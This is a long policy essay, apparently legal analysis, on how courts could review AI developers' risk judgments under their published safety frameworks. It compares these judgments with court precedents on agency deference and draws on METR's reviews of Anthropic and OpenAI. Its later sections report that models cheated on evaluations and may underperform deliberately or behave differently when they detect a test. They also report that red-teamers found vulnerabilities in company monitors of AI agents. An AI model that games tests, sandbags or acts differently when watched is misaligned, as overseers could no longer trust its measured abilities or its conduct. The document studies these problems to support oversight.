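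OpenAI's treatment of nuclear and radiological weapons is more open to challenge. The statute covers both, but OpenAI's upper tiers for weapons refer almost entirely to biological and chemical threats. The company explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting and says it will keep researching the danger. A court might accept that as an honest description of an approach that has no threshold yet. If it didn't, the Attorney General could prove a violation from the published document alone, without testing a model or questioning anyone's judgment.

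## How courts review scientific judgments made under uncertainty

Public bodies, like a developer's safety committee, often have to predict a danger before anyone can measure it. When opponents challenge the prediction in court, a judge who may have no scientific training has to decide how closely to examine it. American judges usually check how the body reached its conclusion and uphold it if the reasoning is sound, even if they would have reached a different one. They developed this approach for government agencies and elected councils, which differ in important ways from a company that wants to release a product.

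### Nuclear waste and the frontiers of science

Nuclear power plants produce waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years, and in the 1970s the United States had nowhere permanent to put it. The National Environmental Policy Act required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider environmental harm before it licensed a plant. The Commission did not want every licensing board to argue about waste separately, so it published a table of standard environmental effects for all of them to use. The Commission assumed in the final version that the most dangerous waste would never leak once workers had sealed the storage site.

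The Commission admitted that this might be wrong. It expected to bury the waste in salt beds several hundred meters underground, and it acknowledged that a geological fault, a meteor strike or human intrusion could let water in. It called the evidence that it would find a suitable site "tentative but favorable". The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and the State of New York challenged the rule. A federal appeals court struck it down because the rule kept the uncertainty from affecting the decision on any particular plant.

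The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1983) gave three reasons for upholding the assumption. The Commission had adopted it for a limited purpose and was studying in separate programs where and how to store waste. The assumption was also one line in a deliberately pessimistic table, in which the Commission assumed, for example, that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the site was sealed. Finally, the Commission was making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science", where courts should generally be most deferential.

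The third reason, taken alone, makes the decision look more deferential than it was. The environmental group had not challenged the Commission's view that a leak was unlikely, so nobody asked the justices to choose between rival scientists. The parties all accepted the uncertainty and disagreed about how to handle it. The Commission had used its best estimate for one line of the table, balanced it with caution elsewhere, and said so openly. O'Connor called the assumption "a policy judgment".

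She asked whether the Commission had considered the relevant factors and explained a rational connection between the facts and its choice. More than forty years later, the country still has no permanent repository for waste from commercial reactors, so nobody can yet check the prediction. A court can still apply her test, because neither question requires knowing whether the waste will leak.

### A railroad and the word "detailed"

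The same environmental law requires a "detailed statement" of a project's effects before an agency approves it. In 2021, the Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railroads, approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Board's report ran to more than 3,600 pages, including about 3,000 pages of supporting material and replies to public comments. A federal appeals court threw out the approval because the Board had not fully analyzed the extra drilling that the railroad would encourage in Utah or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast.

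The Supreme Court reversed in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). *National Environmental Policy Act* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) explains that Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, treated the meaning of "detailed" as a question of law, which a court decides for itself. Whether a particular report is detailed enough is primarily a question of fact, on which a court should accept any choice within a "broad zone of reasonableness".

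This division has mattered more since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Court told federal judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. An agency's chances in court now depend heavily on whether the judge describes a dispute as one about the statute's meaning or the agency's judgment.

Commentators disagree about whether the division is principled. The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* defends it as a sensible split in which courts decide what statutes mean and agencies take the lead on technical matters, such as how much groundwater modeling is enough. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, contrasts the ruling with the Court's growing antagonism toward agencies and notes how suddenly deference became a "bedrock principle".

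The *Harvard Law Review* comment makes the sharpest criticism, which is that Kavanaugh called the meaning of "detailed" a legal question but never said what the word means. If he had held that a detailed statement must fully discuss a project's effects to a court's satisfaction, very little would have been left to the agency. Because he gave no definition, almost the whole dispute became a matter of agency judgment. The comment suggests that the Court should instead work out, case by case, which kinds of words leave room for judgment, as "feasible" might and "detailed" might not.

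A court could make the same mistake with a safety framework. A judge might hold that the meaning of "significantly help" is a question of law, but then accept the developer's view that its model's help is not significant without saying what the phrase means. That would in effect let the developer choose the meaning. The problem could arise over almost the same wording in New York, where a framework must describe each topic "in detail".

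The railroad case could have been decided without strong deference, since Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result by interpreting the law themselves. A railroad has to carry any lawful cargo, so the Board could not have rejected the line because of what oil companies would do with it, and further analysis of drilling could not have changed its decision. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) points out that the majority considered the question "not close". The article argues that an agency can still lose if it missed something major or seems to have acted in bad faith.

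### Tons of pollution and parts per million

California's Supreme Court has left more of these questions to judges. In one case, Fresno County had approved a plan for about 2,500 homes on 942 acres, mostly for people aged 55 and over. State law required an environmental impact report. The county estimated that the development would emit about 117 tons of fine particles a year, plus about 110 tons of one type of ozone-forming gas and 102 tons of another. These amounts were roughly 8 to 11 times the local thresholds for a significant effect.

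The report also described the health effects of such pollutants, including that ozone at 0.10 to 0.40 parts per million impairs breathing. But it never estimated how many parts per million of ozone the development would add, so readers could not tell how many people might become ill, or how badly.

In *Sierra Club v. County of Fresno* (2018), Justice Ming Chin held that the county's environmental impact report was inadequate. He wrote that whether a report explains enough for an outsider to understand the issues is a mixed question of law and fact, which courts should generally review independently. Courts can still defer to the underlying factual decisions, including the choice of one method of analysis over another. The developer argued that courts should review independently only if a required discussion was missing altogether. Chin rejected this because a county could then avoid independent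 review by writing one paragraph with no substance.

The county and the developer, supported by outside briefs, also argued that science could not yet connect emissions to illness in the way the opponents wanted. Chin accepted that this might be true and said that "scientific certainty is not the standard", but the report itself had to explain what was known and why it could go no further. An explanation in a legal brief came too late and was "directed at the wrong audience".

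A developer's transparency report can leave the same gap. A score on a set of laboratory questions, like a figure in tons per year, measures something real without showing how much danger it adds. Under Chin's approach, the developer could choose the test, but a judge would decide whether the report connected the score to the danger or honestly explained why nobody could.

The Fresno decision fits SB 53's reporting duties better than its adherence duty, because Fresno County had a duty to inform. Once the county had properly described the harm, it could still approve the homes if it judged that the benefits outweighed the harm.

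### Cities that apply their own plans

The closest parallel to a developer applying its own framework is a California city applying its general plan. State law requires each city to write and publish a general plan for its development and to make later decisions consistent with it. Until 1971, a general plan was an "interesting study" that bound nobody, much like safety frameworks before 2026.

San Francisco's plan protected the city's finest downtown buildings. The city could allow an owner to demolish one only if public safety required it or if the building retained "no substantial remaining market value". In 2000, the city approved a project that would preserve the front and the dome of the Emporium, a department store dating from 1896, and demolish most of the rest. Opponents said this violated the plan.

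In *San Franciscans Upholding the Downtown Plan* (2002), the developer's consultant had considered five ways to reuse an entire building and analyzed two in detail. It concluded that restoring the building would cost more than the restored building would be worth. The city's own expert independently reviewed the analysis and agreed. The California Court of Appeal upheld the project's approval. It asked only whether substantial evidence supported the city's conclusion, and would have overturned that conclusion only if no reasonable person could have reached it.

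The court gave two reasons for this deference. The body that adopted a plan has "unique competence to interpret those policies" when it applies them. A plan also contains conflicting policies, such as preserving old buildings and attracting new shops, that somebody has to balance.

Authorship explains little of the deference courts give cities on their own plans, which weakens a developer's argument that it deserves deference because it wrote its framework and presumably knows what it meant. Abbott (2014) describes a later San Francisco case about planning policies that voters, not the city government, had written nearly 30 years earlier. The court gave those policies no special status when it reviewed whether a project was consistent with them. If deference came from authorship, the city should have received less when applying policies it hadn't written. The deference seems to come from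 the city's public role in deciding what people may build.

The second reason doesn't transfer well either. A developer may balance safety against usefulness when it sets a threshold, but applying a rule that restricts any model able to complete half of a set of tasks involves no further balancing.

The city also had its own expert check the Emporium valuation before deciding whether to allow the demolition, because the company that wanted to demolish the building had paid for the first study. Under a safety framework, the developer that wants to release the model usually also commissions the tests and makes the decision.

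### The limit in Orange Citizens

Courts stop deferring to cities where the published text is clear. In 2006, a developer bought a former golf course in the city of Orange and planned to build 39 houses on it. The city's general plan marked the land as open space. The city amended the plan to allow the houses, and residents forced a referendum on the amendment.

By then, the developer's lawyer had found a planning commission resolution from 1973 that recommended allowing low-density housing on the site. The city council had apparently accepted the recommendation, but nobody had added it to the public documents. The city now argued that its plan had allowed houses all along, so the referendum would make no difference. In November 2012, 56% of voters rejected the amendment. The lower courts still let the project go ahead, and the appeal court deferred to the city partly because the history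 was confusing.

In *Orange Citizens for Parks and Recreation v. Superior Court* (2016), the California Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Goodwin Liu applied the usual deferential test and found that the city failed it. A member of the public who asked for the plan would have received a map showing open space and nothing that allowed houses. Liu wrote that the plan "means what it says" and that no reasonable person could have read it as the city did.

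This applies directly to disputes about frameworks. Suppose OpenAI had found an old internal memo saying that its misalignment safeguards were only for models with long-range autonomy. If the published text clearly required them for every model with High cybersecurity capability, the memo should not help OpenAI, because outsiders could not have known about it. If the text fairly allowed both readings, as OpenAI maintains, the memo might still be useful evidence of which one OpenAI intended. It would carry more weight if OpenAI had acted on it before anyone complained.

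### What a reviewer can check without redoing the science

A judge can examine a scientific decision in some depth without deciding whether it was correct. The table shows four checks from these cases and how each would apply to a developer's risk judgment.

| Check | In the cases | For a risk judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Did the decision-makers consider the important evidence? | The Commission's staff modeled how contaminated water would spread from a failed storage site | Did the safety committee see every relevant test, including those in which the model did best? |
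| Did they answer the evidence against them? | The Commission named the ways water could get in and explained why it thought them unlikely | Did the committee explain why it discounted a worrying result? |
| Did they follow the method they were supposed to use? | San Francisco applied the market-value test in its plan and had its own expert check the figures | Did the developer run the tests its framework promised, with the tools it promised? |
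| Did they give their reasons at the time? | Fresno County's scientific explanation appeared only in court briefs | Do the reasons appear in the committee's records, or only in its lawyers' arguments? |

An agency can fail such checks. Eighteen days after the nuclear waste decision, the Supreme Court ruled against the federal highway safety agency in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The agency had canceled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it expected manufacturers to install belts that drivers would detach. The Court pointed out that the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court could identify this obvious omission without knowing how many lives airbags would save.

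Judges have disagreed about whether to go further. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in gasoline, Judge David Bazelon wrote that "technically illiterate judges" would review scientific evidence unreliably and should concentrate on improving agencies' procedures. His colleague Harold Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough of the science to tell whether an agency had reasoned properly. The four checks are closer to Bazelon's view, but Leventhal had a point, because a judge who knows nothing about how people test AI models can't tell whether the committee ignored an important result.

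Process-based review is also too narrow for some frameworks. It suits a determination clause, but under an objective trigger a committee could pass all four checks and still be wrong about the model. Under such a trigger, the quality of the committee's work would be evidence for its conclusion, but the state could still disprove that conclusion.

### Whether the reasons for deference fit a developer

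Courts have given several reasons for deferring to public bodies on scientific questions, and a developer's claim to deference depends on how many of those reasons also apply to the developer.

O'Connor began with the fact that Congress had left decisions about nuclear power to itself and to agencies it had chosen, and had given courts only the task of checking that the agencies followed the law. A developer's best argument is that California's legislature also delegated a decision when it let each developer choose its own thresholds. But the legislature did not give developers the power to decide whether they had broken the rules they wrote for themselves. The penalty section sends alleged breaches to court, with no mention of any prior decision by the company.

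The argument from expertise carries over most easily, since a developer's staff usually know more about their model than any outsider does. But O'Connor's argument about the frontiers of science assumed that the Commission's experts understood the frontier better than others did. If a developer admits that it has no robust way to measure one of its model's abilities, its staff may know the model's behavior well and still be poor judges of that ability. They may also be experts in the wrong subject. An engineer who understands how a model learns may not know whether a novice could follow its advice in a laboratory.

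Public bodies also make their decisions on a public record. The railroad board held six public meetings and received more than 1,900 comments before it published its final report, so critics could object in advance and a court could see how the board had replied. A developer tests a model in private and publishes a summary around the time of release. Outsiders have had no chance by then to point out a missing test, and a judge may not learn of it until the state obtains the company's files. Developers could change this more easily than anything else on the list, for example by publishing their reasons for each threshold decision and answering objections before release.

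A city council and a developer also differ in accountability. The Orange voters who disliked their council's decision overturned it by popular vote, and they could also have voted out the council. People who dislike a developer's risk judgment can stop buying its products, but that gives little recourse to someone who worries about a pandemic and was never a customer. The developer can also amend its framework without asking anyone, whereas a California city must hold public hearings before it changes its general plan.

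Public bodies have also been less impartial than the theory of deference implies. San Francisco expected the Emporium project to bring it about $14 million a year in tax revenue, and the court still deferred to the city, so a financial interest does not automatically rule out deference. But the supervisors who voted for the project could not keep the money, and they answered both to residents who wanted the old building and to residents who wanted the jobs. By contrast, the executives who decide whether to release a model often own shares in the company, and a delay can cost the company far more than SB 53's maximum penalty.

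A catastrophe would hurt the developer too, and many safety staff care deeply about preventing one. These incentives toward caution are weaker when each company believes that a competitor will release a similar model next month anyway.

Expertise is therefore the only reason for deference that applies strongly to a developer. It supports giving the developer's analysis weight as evidence, but not deferring to its conclusion.

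### The business judgment rule

American courts defer to private companies when shareholders sue directors over a decision that lost money. They presume that the directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith, and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. This is the business judgment rule, and directors who satisfy it don't have to show that their decision was right.

The rule does have a procedural minimum. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court denied the rule's protection to directors who had approved the sale of their company, Trans Union, after a two-hour meeting. They had relied on a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive and had not read the merger agreement. The price was well above the market price of the shares, but the directors had not informed themselves about what the company was worth.

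A developer's lawyers might argue that the business judgment rule, which protects directors as they pursue the company's gains, also covers a decision to release a model. The usual justifications for the rule make this hard to accept. Shareholders choose to invest, can sell their shares, and can spread their money over many companies so that one bad decision does little harm. They also want directors to take some risks, because risky projects can be profitable. The people whom a safety framework is supposed to protect from that risk-taking never chose the risk, can't sell it, and receive little of the profit.

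The business judgment rule also concerns only directors' liability to shareholders, not whether the company broke the law. In *Miller v. American Telephone & Telegraph* (1974), shareholders sued over AT&T's failure to collect a debt of about $1.5 million from the Democratic National Committee. Whether to pursue a debt is normally a business judgment, but the federal appeals court held that the rule would not protect the directors if the decision amounted to an illegal campaign contribution. If California fined a developer for violating its own framework, the rule might help the directors if shareholders sued them over the fine, but it would not be a defense to the fine itself.

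California has extended similar deference to homeowners' associations, which are private bodies that apply their own rules. In *Lamden v. La Jolla Shores* (1999), an association decided to treat a building's termites patch by patch instead of fumigating the whole structure. The state's Supreme Court deferred to the board because it had investigated reasonably, acted in good faith and chosen between methods of doing work it was responsible for.

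Eleven years later, in *Dover Village Association v. Jennison*, another association claimed the same deference for its reading of its rules, under which a homeowner had to pay for a leaking sewer pipe. A California appeal court refused to defer because the dispute was over what the rules meant. The two cases give a developer some support for deference when it chooses between two adequate filters, but none when it interprets its own threshold. Even the termite decision is only a partial precedent, because the association's members elected the board and shared the cost of its mistakes.

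### The value judgment inside a technical one

Some philosophers of science deny that whether to accept a scientific claim is ever a purely technical question, the kind on which deference to experts seems most natural. Richard Rudner made the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Deciding how bad a mistake would be is a value judgment, so accepting the hypothesis involves one too.

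Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". A little arithmetic shows how it affects a release decision. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, *C* the cost of restricting a model that is in fact safe, and *L* the expected loss from releasing one that is not. Restricting the model costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and releasing it costs *pL*. Restriction is the better choice when

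*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Take the model that completed 18 of 40 tasks, which on one simple assumption has about a 27% chance of being able to complete at least half of the whole class. Suppose that restricting it unnecessarily would cost $50 million. Three committees could accept every test result and still disagree about what to do:

| Expected loss from wrongly releasing the model | Restrict if the probability is above | Decision at 27% |
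|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5% | Restrict |
| $100 million | 33% | Release |
| $1 million (the maximum fine and nothing else) | 98% | Release |

The first two committees might disagree only about how likely criminals are to misuse the model, which is partly a factual question. The third differs in whose losses it counts. No real company would consider only the fine, but any company that gives its own losses more weight than other people's will demand stronger evidence of danger than the public would want, even if it reports every score accurately.

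Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) to choices that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, a study from the 1970s, researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, and examined their livers for cancer. Other pathologists later reexamined the same slides, once for the federal environmental agency and once for the paper industry, and the counts differed. Some slides were borderline, and the totals don't show how each pathologist chose to classify them. A pathologist who worries more about missing a cancer-causing chemical than about needless regulation has a reason to call a borderline slide malignant, and one with the opposite worry has a reason to call it benign.

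AI tests also have borderline cases, like the slides. Someone has to decide whether a model that broke into a network after a hint has completed the task, how many attempts to allow it, and when to stop looking for better prompts. Each choice affects the score, so even the 27% in the table may already reflect someone's view of which mistake is worse.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The testers would report 27%, and someone else would decide whether that is too high. Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports 27% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 27%, and had to decide when the evidence for that was good enough. Jeffrey's approach also works better for counts of completed tasks than for the doubts virologists had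 about a model's laboratory instructions, since nobody has a reliable way to turn those doubts into a number.

Isaac Levi also replied in 1960 that scientists can avoid weighing consequences in each case by following the standards of evidence their profession has already set, such as a 95% level of confidence. That is true, but the profession made a value choice when it set the standard, and a standard designed for journal articles may be poorly suited to assessing a possible weapon.

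Douglas herself limits the role of values. They can properly affect how much evidence someone demands, but they are not evidence. A committee may require extra proof before it clears a model because a mistake would be terrible, but it must not treat the expense of a delay as evidence that the model is safe.

Courts have a reason to divide a developer's risk judgment into two parts. The first is estimating the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. Knowledge of AI helps with that, so a court has good reason to give the developer's estimate weight. The second is deciding how high that probability may be before the public deserves protection, which requires an authority that training in computer science does not give. Congress made such a decision when it gave veterans the benefit of the doubt, the rule at issue in Bufkin. It made another when it let the Environmental Protection Agency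 regulate fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. In the leaded gasoline case, the court read "endanger" to cover a significant risk of harm, so the agency could act before anyone had proved that the harm was occurring.

O'Connor's opinion fits this division better than its most famous sentence suggests. She deferred to the Commission on both a policy judgment and a prediction, which she could do because Congress had given it authority over both.

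A developer can argue that the California legislature gave it a similar authority by letting developers write their own thresholds. This is partly right, because a company may state in its framework that it will act only when tests establish a danger, and a court would then have to apply that rule, however incautious it seems. But the company makes this choice when it publishes the framework, where the public and its competitors can see it. If it could change the rule for each model after seeing the score and the release date, it could avoid the published threshold whenever it wanted.

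## What outside assessors can check in a risk judgment

Before a court gives weight to a developer's estimate of what a model can do, it needs to know what the estimate is based on and how much of that an outsider can check. The best public record of both comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that has been reviewing Anthropic's risk judgments since October 2025.

### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for this ability, so the tests could no longer distinguish a model just below the threshold from one well above it. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated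 R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 45%. If all 16 employees had put it at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would still have had good reason to worry.

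Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been forecasting a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

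METR also doubted that employees can judge such things well. In a randomized trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The survey's wording may have made employees' answers even less reliable, because the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

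METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own test results and on months of public use without a credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence to rely on.

### How an outsider can check an estimate

Financial auditors face a similar problem because company accounts contain many estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US public companies, lets an auditor test the process behind an estimate, compare it with an independent estimate, or check what happened afterwards. METR did something like all three with Opus 4.6 when it examined the survey closely, consulted its own tests and considered how the model had performed in public use.

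The checks showed that Anthropic's process was weak but its conclusion was probably right. A developer in that position could still have broken a separate promise to assess the model carefully, even though it would not have skipped a required safeguard.

Evidence that emerges after a risk judgment needs more care in a lawsuit than in a review. Months of harmless public use help to show what Opus 4.6 could do, but they can't show that Anthropic's judgment in February was reasonable, because Anthropic didn't have that evidence then. This kind of evidence also doesn't exist for a model that a company uses only internally.

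One of METR's disagreements with Anthropic was about which ability is dangerous, not the quality of the evidence, so further tests of Opus 4.6 could not resolve it. Anthropic had treated the model's inability to fully automate research as enough to show that the risk was low. METR marked that step "uncertain". It argued that progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

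### Why more testing may leave the doubt in place

Evaluators are finding it hard to supply better tests, which are the natural thing to ask for when a survey is weak. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Evaluators run out of hard tasks. METR often measures a model by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours. The 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so if a framework had set a threshold at 24 hours, assessors could not have said with any confidence whether the model had crossed it.

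The difficulty was worse by June, when METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the results fitted the existing trend and Anthropic had supplied some further evidence. This inference is reasonable, but it would be a weak basis for ruling out a capability, because a threshold is meant to catch models that depart from the trend.

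Proxy evaluations also miss some weaknesses. On a separate, open-ended research task, METR saw Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. A test with a clearly defined goal and an automatic score would not reveal this, so a developer that used only such tests could overestimate how well its model does research. A developer could also underestimate a model by giving it poor software, as in the invented example of 18 and 23 tasks out of 40.

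Short access periods limit what outsiders can do about this. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days. It ran a few tests of its own, but based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member) and on what it knew about earlier models. Anthropic could also review and edit the text. A court should ask what an independent evaluation consisted of, because an outsider can check the reasoning in a risk judgment without verifying the developer's numbers behind it.

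A score can also mislead if the model cheated, which makes it look more capable than it is, or deliberately underperformed, which makes it look less capable. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to read the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR thought GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. That view depended partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, which METR used to gain confidence that its results were not misleading.

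Models can sometimes recognize that someone is testing them, and this can change how they behave. The problem is most serious for tests of misalignment, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test might not behave well elsewhere. Repeating the same test would make the misleading result look more precise without correcting it.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its framework required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help novices make certain weapons. In one exercise, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 scored 63%. Writing a plan is much easier than making a weapon, but Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It applied the safeguards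 as a precaution, without having determined that the model had crossed it.

An outsider could fairly easily check Anthropic's judgment that real doubt remained, because the gap between 25% and 63% is strong evidence that it did. Anthropic also had little reason to exaggerate the doubt, since the safeguards cost it money and inconvenienced some customers.

It is harder for outsiders to confirm that a model is below a risk threshold than that it has crossed one. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological weapons. To confirm a judgment like this, a reviewer has to believe that no reasonable combination of tools, effort and expertise would have produced a worse result, and that the company tried hard enough to find one.

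Outside assessors can conclude more from a model's success on a test than from its failure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practicing attacks. Its results in December 2026 supported OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. If a model breaks into a simulated network without help, it has shown that it can do so, even if the testers didn't use the best software. The remaining question is whether it could also break into the well-defended real systems that OpenAI's definition refers to.

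One successful attack can refute a company's claim about its safeguards. METR lists two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside a company, one at Anthropic in March 2026 and one at OpenAI in October. Both found new vulnerabilities. Such an attack gives a court concrete evidence to assess, though it doesn't settle how serious a vulnerability must be before a safeguard is no longer "sufficient."

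Companies can also be wrong about whether a safeguard was running. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes how the company then revised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The original rating was a risk judgment, but it rested on a factual mistake about past events, which an auditor with access to the logs might have caught without knowing any biology.

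### The factor of two

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came closer to contradicting Anthropic than any other formal review has. METR thought that by July 15 the company might already have crossed its threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress, but it agreed with Anthropic that the models of that date posed a low risk of catastrophe.

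Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a separate question from whether it is safe, and the adherence duty depends only on the first. A developer that promises to act when a model crosses a threshold has to act even if it correctly believes that the model is safe. An outside expert's testimony that the risk was low would therefore not tell a court whether the developer had kept its promise.

METR also saw how the public version of the report differed from the private one. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly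 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A court could compare the two versions without deciding how fast research was going. It would judge whether the public sentence was misleading by applying the ban on false statements, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic could point out that its best estimate was below 2. But only someone who had read the private version could have raised the issue.

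METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on more of the company's data. Between August 12 and October 29, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and interviews with researchers. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

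The number is much softer than it sounds. METR's main analysis used an index that combines many benchmarks, which had been rising at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. As Brinsa reports:

| What METR varied | Range for the acceleration |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty in each model's score (METR's confidence interval) | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
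| What would not have surprised the team, all evidence considered | 1.3 to 3 |

Every one of these ranges includes 2. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well, so more computing time would not show which is right. A slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 might also have made the later speedup look larger. The threshold concerns the cause of the speedup as well as the pace of progress. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, while Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

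News coverage soon dropped some of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported in its opening summary that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the summary didn't mention the limit to well-specified tasks. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had also said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A lawyer could cite this larger number, but it measures how productive people feel, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

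One outsider reached the opposite conclusion. Anthropic had stated in a filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she was giving a personal view and had not seen the unredacted assessment. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had determined the threshold was met. This shows that an informed reader of public evidence can sometimes reach an answer before the company does, though it doesn't show who was right about July.

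Readers can't easily check METR's work either. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and describe where redactions mattered, but it warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Missing data can change the answer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full report.

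### Assessors inside the companies

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR, which agreed with the assessment in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR again saw an unredacted text for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and found the evidence generally clear.

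Reviewers with more access have not always had more freedom to publish. Anthropic could veto the review of the Opus 4.6 survey, though it neither did so nor redacted anything. It could also veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Those reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check. Even an unused veto may influence what a reviewer chooses to write.

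Anthropic announced different terms in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff received access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic gave up any veto over their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. These terms come much closer to what a court would want from an independent witness.

OpenAI followed in November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which four organizations will work inside the company. Their assignments differ:

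- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will test four claims, among them that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards and that any reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months.
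- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety.

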